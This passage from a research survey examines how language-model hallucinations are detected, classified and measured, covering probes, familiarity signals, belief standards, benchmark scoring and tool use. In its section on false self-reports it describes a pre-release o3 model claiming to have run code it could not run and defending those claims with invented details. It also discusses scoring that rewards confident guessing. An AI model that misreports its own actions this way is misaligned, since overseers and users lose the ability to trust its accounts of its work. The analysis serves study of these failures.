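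This signal comes too late to prevent the error, because the network computes its activations at "Hartford" only after the software has picked that token. They can still influence a later correction. An earlier signal, at the end of the question, had an AUC of 0.76. The activations there are the same whichever answer the software then samples, so they can indicate how likely the model is to get the question right, but not which of its answers is right.

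In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or where no answer was clearly the most common. They conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still repeatedly generate a wrong one. The result shows that activations can distinguish right from wrong answers to a single question. But an outside program selected the answers, using a probe trained on human-supplied labels, and without it the model kept giving the wrong answers.

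The probes also detected errors better when a model's answers varied. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Farquhar and colleagues' "confabulations", which are wrong and arbitrary, therefore seem easier to detect from a model's internal states than the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues also call confabulations.

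*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines where such signals come from, using 12 models and four sets of questions. It blocks the flow of information from the key words of the question and checks whether the probe's output changes. It concludes that some outputs depend on this flow, while others depend only on information in the generated answer. A signal of the second kind might reflect how plausible the answer looks by itself, which would make it unreliable when a plausible answer belongs to a different question.

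### Errors that look like correct recall

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. It may complete the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland" because it has to name some city. Both kinds of answer can be false, but Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the model's internal states are very different in the two cases.

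The researchers gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a fact in the Wikidata database. For every wrong answer, they blocked the network's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, because the answer depended on what the network had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

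The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in that model, as AUCs.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

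The measure in the last row did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, even though it doesn't describe the network. This suggests that much of what the probes detected was how often the subject had appeared in training. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a network is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They counted an error as associated only if it relied on the subject's name, as correct answers do. They acknowledge this, and they also altered the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which they had not used to define the groups. This again affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. An AUC of 0.69 means the two groups still differ somewhat, but too little to tell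 them apart reliably.

Example A is probably an associated error, because the standard axioms of arithmetic are named after Peano and the two words often appear together. Associated errors also make up a larger share of all errors when the subject is better known. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly a third of the errors were of the kind that probes tend to miss.

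### Detectors that learn the dataset

A probe that detects a general sign of falsehood should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they seldom beat a simple method that used only the output tokens' probabilities. The measure was also generous, because it treated an AUC of 0.2 as equivalent to 0.8, although a probe that scores 0.2 usually ranks wrong answers above right ones. Probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

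Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced some successful results to differences in hallucination rates between tasks. The RAGTruth dataset contains three tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. One model hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the third task, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two. A leading detector had an AUC of about 0.73 on the whole dataset, but its AUCs on the separate tasks were 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. A classifier that ignored the response and labelled everything from the third task a hallucination had an AUC of 0.71.

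A detector could therefore do well by recognising the prompt's format, which a simple probe could identify perfectly from the activations. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. A good score on one mixed dataset is thus little evidence of a general signal, though one may still exist.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) report more successful transfer in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They had one model read a passage followed by a sentence and trained a probe to detect sentences that the passage did not support. The probe did very well on news articles and lost little accuracy when trained on one news dataset and tested on another. It did less well on stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut. In both news datasets, however, another language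 model had written the supported and unsupported sentences under different instructions, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize deliberately inserted details.

The activations in this experiment come from a model reading the text, which may not be the model that wrote it. They are therefore not evidence that the writing model registered the error.

### Familiar names and reliable facts

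Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separates whether a model has come across a name from whether it gets the facts right, a distinction many earlier experiments had not made. The study covers four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each version received questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category.

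Brzezinka measured how concentrated neuron activity was at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The measure is Σpᵢ², where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and pᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaⱼ² is its share of the total squared activation. It equals 0.1 if ten neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, and 0.01 if a hundred are. Activity tended to be more spread out for unfamiliar names. The better of this and a related measure separated famous from invented names with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, and a trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00.

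The strangeness of invented names explains little of this result, because the measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well. They were much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82, so the signal indicates how familiar a name is rather than whether the athlete exists.

Probes could detect familiarity almost perfectly even in the smallest model, but not accuracy. Under a strict standard, the four models, in order of size, answered correctly every time for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Models often correctly identified an athlete, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, but then added a title he had never won. Among the famous athletes, probes for correct answers had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the standard. Brzezinka treats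 even the highest figure as only suggestive because it rests on 42 names.

Comparing several sampled answers predicted correctness better, with AUCs of up to 0.87. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, about whom nearly every answer was wrong, so familiarity could have helped. The result can't be fairly compared with those from the harder test, which used only famous athletes.

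Probes for familiarity also transferred well between categories. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost perfectly on the other two groups, but some probes trained on cities did badly on people, partly because the prompts used "who is" for people and "what is" for cities. When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities.

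Despite this signal, the Bielik models gave only two refusals and one hedged answer in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people. The prompt asked for an answer in one sentence, which may have discouraged refusals. But with the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones. An observer could therefore detect familiarity from the internal states of both model families, but it seemed to make much difference to the answers only in Gemma.

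### Signals that change the output

Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects the output by changing the signal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activation that they could match to a concept, and traced how some features affect others. They found that the features that lead Claude to say it lacks the information to answer are active by default. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses them and Claude answers. When it is about the unknown name Michael Batkin, they stay active and Claude declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

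Some false answers seem to arise this way without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity feature may still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes something up. This could explain some cases of Example B, because the names of real authors may be familiar even though the article doesn't exist.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar patterns in a different family of models. Steering a chat model by strengthening these patterns could make it refuse to answer questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. They had identified the patterns in the base model, before its chat training, and infer that this training repurposed an existing mechanism. An informal follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the experiments to Arabic. When prompted in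 Arabic, the model sometimes placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering also worked on this false association.

These results suggest a possible case of misrepresentation under teleosemantics. If training gave the known-entity feature the function of letting answers through only when the model has the information, the feature fails at that function when it lets an invented answer through. But its error is about whether the model can answer, not about who wrote the article. The experiment doesn't require another state that represents the article as existing.

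Training can also connect a signal to refusals, but this works poorly for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions that had produced them.

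*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, reports that models use internal confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. In every model tested, stated confidence helped to predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of its possible answers. However, stated confidence was a worse guide than those probabilities to whether the answers were correct. The confidence that controls a model's behaviour therefore isn't simply its best available evidence of being right.

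*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) reports training ten models, and a probe on their activations, to predict how accurately the models would answer questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The paper mainly examines whether a model learns to assess its own knowledge or only learns which questions tend to be hard, a method that can fail when the questions change.

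Other researchers try to make the uncertainty a model expresses match its internal confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that suitable prompts and rewards consistently improve this match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) estimates internal confidence from how consistent a model's answers are. By that standard, a model that credited Peano with the theorem every time would be reporting its internal state faithfully if it expressed complete confidence, even though the attribution was wrong.

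A familiarity signal that controls refusals partly meets the criterion for a checkable assertion. It can change what the system does next, and it depends to some extent on truth, since only 5% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects were correct, compared with 52% for the most popular. The signal can therefore prevent many false assertions about obscure people, but it can't check individual assertions about famous ones. For example, the name Lewandowski is equally familiar in true and false claims.

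### False accounts of a model's own workings

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When someone asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding each column and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

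The explanation is false in the same way as Example C, because it reports a process that did not take place. Researchers could trace the activations that produced the sum, but those activations did not determine the explanation. So even when an internal state carries the relevant information, a model's report may come from what people usually write.

An even closer parallel is Claude's behavior when researchers asked it for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no sign of one in the network. They could have missed it, since their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes. Addition is the stronger example because the researchers found evidence that Claude used a different method from the one it described.

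### Whether any of these states resembles a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually mark true sentences as true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
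- **Coherence.** If the state marks a sentence as true, it should mark the sentence's negation as false, and it should treat two wordings of the same claim alike. It should also extend to combinations of claims.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way for different subjects.
- **Use.** The network should use the state as a belief when it produces its output.

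Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth in any dataset researchers can label, such as being both true and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had previously tested a well-known probe that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as one denying that Paris is the capital of France. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" may be about as coherent as "this is true". However, researchers can test coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether an even number of swallows flew over Cuneo on the day Peano was born, but a network's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

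The signals that Orgad and colleagues found at the answer token are accurate within a dataset but do badly on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a reversed signal as a different way of encoding truth, so their standard is stricter than the one on which these probes already did poorly. They also treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a network could encode truth in many separate ways without having one state that researchers could read for every subject.

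Familiarity has the opposite strengths. It works across several kinds of name and, in some models, affects the output. But it concerns a name or a topic, while a belief has to be about a claim. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and its negation contain the same familiar name, so familiarity cannot distinguish them and fails coherence completely.

Researchers looking for false beliefs may do better to study the recall processes behind associated errors, because these resemble the processes behind correct answers. Someone who sincerely believes that Peano proved the theorem presumably recalls it much as other people recall that Gödel did. To support the claim that a model has such a belief, researchers would need to show that the state behind the error also leads the model to reject the negation, accept paraphrases and draw the appropriate conclusions. The error might instead come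 from a strong link between "Peano" and "arithmetic", which might have none of these effects.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state that seems to mark a sentence as true by altering the state so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model then does worse at tasks that depend on the sentence, this is evidence that it was using the state. In a related test, O'Neill and colleagues added their direction to a generating model, or removed it, and the rate of hallucination changed. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the direction normally does so in the way a belief would, because changing a network's activations may change its output for many reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that there are still no comprehensive tests of use, since researchers don't know enough about what else determines a network's output.

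### What familiarity implies for causal accounts

The name of an obscure athlete has a chain of earlier uses behind it, unlike an invented name. If this causal contact left a clear mark inside the network, the two kinds of name should look different there. In Bielik they looked fairly similar, and both differed sharply from famous names. So familiarity is not a sign that a name refers to a real person. A network may have no useful trace of a real person's name, while "Sherlock Holmes" is presumably very familiar though he never existed.

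This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the content of the *activations* by what causes them, though not for the causal theory of reference. The most direct cause of a familiar state is the name's frequent appearance in the training text. By Dretske's standard, the state carries information about that text at least as clearly as about an athlete. It could help make a thought about Lewandowski in particular only if it were combined with other states that distinguish him from other famous people.

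Researchers can sometimes find and alter states this specific. In one experiment, they asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". In another experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

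The same method could test whether the invented name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. The evidence that it does would be strong if features for Robespierre were active before the name appeared, and if replacing them with features for Saint-Just changed the biography to fit Saint-Just. If no features for Robespierre were active, the name might refer to nobody, even if the biography fit Robespierre well.

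## Measuring false assertions by behaviour and by tool use

For most published hallucination rates, researchers ask a model questions whose answers they already know and count its mistakes, without using probes. Two published rates for the same model can differ by a factor of 25 because evaluators disagree about which answers to count and what to divide by.

### One set of answers, several rates

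Suppose a system with a search tool is asked 1,000 factual questions. It gets 700 right, declines to answer 120 and gets 180 wrong. It could have checked 135 of the wrong answers with the tool. These results give at least four rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Definition of hallucination it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 180/1,000 = 18% | False assertion, counted per question |
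| Wrong answers among answers given | 180/880 = 20% | False assertion, counted per assertion |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 180/300 = 60% | Confident error, where the alternative was to abstain |
| Checkable errors among wrong answers | 135/180 = 75% | False assertion that the system could have checked but didn't |

The 60% figure is easy to misread because the rate can rise without any increase in false assertions. Suppose the model learns the answers to 100 of the 120 questions it declined. It now has 800 right answers, 20 abstentions and the same 180 wrong answers, so the rate rises to 180/200, or 90%.

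Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, uses this third calculation for its "hallucination rate" and counts partly correct answers as not correct. In fall 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is 69% of those it didn't answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

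A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the original benchmark, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all the questions, respectively.

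In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also lowered the predecessor's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%, and said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the models' performance. The two companies' figures are compatible, because a model can give wrong answers to half of the hard questions it fails to answer correctly and still make few false statements in ordinary use.

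### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Nothing else in a text usually indicates when someone was born, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

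The general result compares producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but false ones. We can turn a model into a classifier by counting an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this classifier is wrong at a rate m, on a test made up half of valid outputs and half of false ones, then the share of false outputs the model generates is at least

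2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text on the outputs it classes as valid. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often produce false ones, unless it departs from the training text by, for example, always declining to answer.

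Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

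Suppose the system in the constructed example guessed on the 120 questions it had declined and got 20 of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to 72%, and its false answers from 180 to 280. It would rank higher on a benchmark that counts only right answers. If developers select models by such scores, teleosemantics gives no reason to count a confident guess as a malfunction.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

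p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. Artificial Analysis' net score in effect deducts one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model can still improve its expected score by asserting something that has a 45% chance of being false.

This would discourage guesses like the three birthdays. It would do less to prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence. If a model gave "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" a 95% chance of being true, it would still assert the sentence with t = 0.9.

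### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim and colleagues try to separate errors that a model can avoid under a different prompt from those it can't. They asked each question in its original form and in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, with several instructions and five settings for how the software picks tokens. If the model answered the original prompt correctly, there was no error to classify. Otherwise, the question received one of three labels:

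- **Semantic illusion.** At least one of the other prompts or settings produced the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** None produced the correct answer, but at least one response expressed uncertainty.
- **Confabulation.** Every response was wrong and none expressed uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

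Testing more prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts after later wrong ones. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how many answers a model can't reach. Labels based on about ten paraphrases mostly agreed with those based on all 30.

The labels describe questions, but hallucination in their sense is a property of responses. If a model confidently gives a false answer to the original question but says "I don't know" to one paraphrase, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. If a model declines the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the definitions count this as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination.

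The first of these problems greatly affects the results. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were classified as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty changed these figures to 4% and 32%. The added instruction reclassified most confabulations but did not correct the answers to the original prompts.

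A semantic illusion may also be a series of guesses, one of which happened to be right. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues tested whether the paraphrases gave away information about the answer and found that they didn't, but the correct answers could still have been lucky guesses.

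The experimenters do all the checking because they have the correct answers. When a model answers five paraphrases of a question correctly and 25 incorrectly, its answers alone don't show which five are correct, and a majority vote might select a wrong answer. The model could detect that its answers disagree if the surrounding program fed them back to it, but when it confabulates the same answer every time, there is no disagreement to detect. So "accessible knowledge", as Kim and colleagues use the phrase, is knowledge that can be elicited by someone who already has the correct answers.

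They also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and short factual questions. The methods saw only the original prompt. When the labelling included the invitation to admit uncertainty, the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates missed 50% of confabulations, 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of cases of expressed uncertainty. Results varied so much among these seven that the ranking of the three categories is only suggestive. The difference in correction was clearer, as the methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% of the confabulations.

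Of the uncertainty signals, those from internal states were best at detecting confabulations, though they were worse at detecting semantic illusions. This fits poorly with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes did worse on errors a model kept repeating, although the two studies group errors differently.

Results in this field are hard to compare partly because papers define hallucination differently. Of the 91 papers audited, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source and 4% as an inconsistency within a response. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

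### Errors where the information was missing

A model that gives a wrong answer may have had the information it needed or lacked it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, classified this in advance. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups, each with a different reason to expect that the model lacked the answer:

- The question was about a person, place or work that they had invented.
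- The event happened after the model's training data ended.
- The fact was real but obscure.
- The question asked for a value that they had deleted from a document in the prompt.

Fourteen models were tested with all tools switched off, and any response for which the provider reported extra reasoning was excluded. Software then sorted the answers into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified false answers. Unqualified false answers made up 11% of responses from Claude 4.5 Haiku and 65% from GPT-4o mini.

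These percentages are probably too high, because people who classified a sample of 560 responses found considerably more abstentions and hedges than the software had. The comparison between models was more reliable than the percentages themselves.

One of the scores drops whenever a model gives an unqualified answer, even a correct one, while another drops only for false answers. The first therefore treats a lucky guess as a fault, as Bernecker's definition of confabulation does. But models gave correct, unqualified answers to 24% of the questions about obscure facts, presumably in part because they had learned some of those facts rather than guessed. For these questions, the label "unavailable" was only a prediction that models wouldn't know the answers.

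The deleted values allow a firmer test because the researchers controlled what was in the document. They restored the missing value in 259 documents and repeated the questions. Across 3,624 comparisons, models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. Their caution about missing values was therefore more than a general habit of refusing. Şenol and colleagues didn't run this control for the other three groups. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 restored questions correctly but came twelfth of the 14 models overall, so its low score can't be due to trouble reading a short document.

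Doing well on missing values didn't predict doing well on invented people and places. Nova Pro ranked first on missing values but tenth on invented people and places, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh and first. With only 14 models, the true relationship could be stronger than it looks. Still, recognizing that a document lacks some information may well be a different ability from recognizing that one hasn't learned something.

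Şenol and colleagues also asked each model to report its confidence after every answer, and to report zero if it had given no answer. The models reported zero after 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some often reported values such as 0.95 instead, perhaps to express confidence that abstaining was right. We can interpret a confidence score only if we know which claim it is about, so the researchers left abstentions out of their measure of calibration.

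### Counting errors that the system could have caught

Calculating the 75% in the constructed example requires judging whether the system had the means to find each error, which none of these studies does. Someone who knows that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem can easily find a page that refutes Example A, but a system that attributes the theorem to Peano has to come up with a search that would expose the mistake. An evaluator who has the correct answers would therefore overestimate what the system could have checked.

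A fairer procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Record which tools the system had, how much time it had to use them, and whether their results reached the network.
2. Give each assertion to a separate checker, who has the same tools and time but not the correct answer.
3. Include true assertions as well as false ones. Otherwise a checker who objected to everything would make every error look avoidable.
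4. Count a kind of assertion as checkable if the checker objects to false instances clearly more often than to true ones.
5. Read the system's log to see whether it ran a suitable check, and what it did with the result.

The last step separates errors that need different fixes. For example, the system might have made 100 of the 135 checkable errors without running any check, and the other 35 after seeing a result that contradicted its answer. More searching might prevent the first kind of error but not the second.

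Checking may also miss some checkable errors. If the search caught 95% of the 135 errors, it would find about 128. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of, say, 600 correct answers, the system would have to defend or withdraw 30 of them. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a false answer does, which the rate alone doesn't measure.

### False reports of a system's own actions

Evaluators need a different method to grade Example C, "I ran the tests and they all passed". They have to compare that statement with what the system did.

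In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them with more invented details. One possible explanation Transluce considered was that the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so the model could no longer read that reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

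This explanation affects how we classify the reports. If the network couldn't read any record of its earlier work, a question about that work prompted it to produce whatever programmers usually write. But if the system's instructions list its tools and none of them runs code, the network has evidence against "I ran the code", even without a log.

Grading only the finished work can miss such reports. Artificial Analysis tests agents on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks in which each piece of work is compared with the documents supplied. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that, under the main measure, a submission with a serious factual error such as an invented citation scores zero. This penalises Example B, but an agent that falsely claimed to have read every document could pass if its work was otherwise sound. The scoring also leaves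 an agent some reason to cite a case it isn't sure exists, if omitting a required citation would fail the task too.

A system may receive evidence and still not change what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An evaluator who recorded only whether the evidence was available would miss this failure.

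### Whether search and code reduce errors

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but give two reasons to doubt that it will eliminate them. First, if a search finds nothing useful, scoring that counts only right answers still rewards guessing. Second, some errors aren't caused by missing documents. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there are two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

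A one-line program would help with the letters, but a library search would not. R1 used no outside tool and spelled the word out, which is also an operation whose outcome depends on the truth. Whether a claim can be checked therefore depends on how well the available operations fit it, and having more tools doesn't guarantee that one will be suitable.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that outside information helps less than one might hope. The three of their 14 methods that supply new knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that worked while the model generated its answer, or afterwards, corrected almost none. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about tool use, because none of the three knowledge-supplying methods was an agent that decided when to look something up, and one came from a paper on editing the knowledge stored in a model.

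By contrast, the models Şenol and colleagues tested answered almost every question correctly once the value was in the document. Their task was easy, since each document was short and stated the answer explicitly. Even so, the two results together suggest that finding the right record is often harder than reading it, and that a system has to recognise when to search. *AA-Omniscience* adds that a model which knows less but seldom guesses may suit work with tools, because it can use them for the questions it can't answer.

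### A test that varies causal contact and checking separately

In ordinary models, causal contact and the means of checking tend to go together. A well-documented fact has shaped much of the training text and is also easy to look up. Şenol and colleagues came closest to separating them when they deleted and restored values, but they varied only what was in the prompt. A fuller test could vary both what a model learned and what it could look up:

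1. Researchers take 4,000 newly catalogued museum objects and store each one in one of ten rooms, chosen at random.
2. For half of the objects, they write training text that gives the correct room. For the rest, they write equally fluent text that gives a room drawn at random. They train one model on all of it.
3. The model can search a catalogue. For half of the objects in each group, the record gives the true room. For the others, the record looks similar but doesn't mention a room.
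4. The model names a room for each object, then searches, and then keeps, changes or withdraws its answer.

The names refer to real objects in every case, so the history of the words gives each answer a definite content. The cases differ in whether the facts about location had any influence on what the model learned.

| | Record gives the room | Record omits the room |
|---|---|---|
| **Training text followed the facts** | First answers mostly true; search can expose the errors | First answers mostly true; search can't expose the errors |
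| **Training text ignored the facts** | About 90% of first answers false; search can expose them | About 90% of first answers false; search can't expose them |

The first answers have to be recorded separately, because a successful search creates a new causal link between the object's location and the network. For the second stage, a useful measure is

P(abandons the first answer | it was false) − P(abandons the first answer | it was true).

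A system that abandoned all its answers after searching, or kept them all, would score zero. A system that used the catalogue well would score close to 1 in the left-hand column, whichever text it had learned from. A much lower score in the bottom-left cell would mean that the system kept what it had learned even when the record contradicted it. The score in the right-hand column should be near zero unless the model had some other sign of which answers were wrong.

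The test would measure how much contact and checking each contribute to false assertions, but it wouldn't by itself settle what gives the network's states their content. Before the search, the network has no information about whether a record will mention the room, so its states should be alike in both columns. Someone who thinks that content depends on an available check would have to say either that similar states have different contents or that their content depends on the system's general ability to search.

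Reports like Example C are harder to fit into this design, because the log may be the network's only source of information about what happened. Researchers could still randomize whether the surrounding program runs the tests and whether it shows the network the log. If the log is hidden, the network should be equally likely to claim that the tests ran whether or not they did. If that is still true when the log is visible, lack of access can't explain the false claims.
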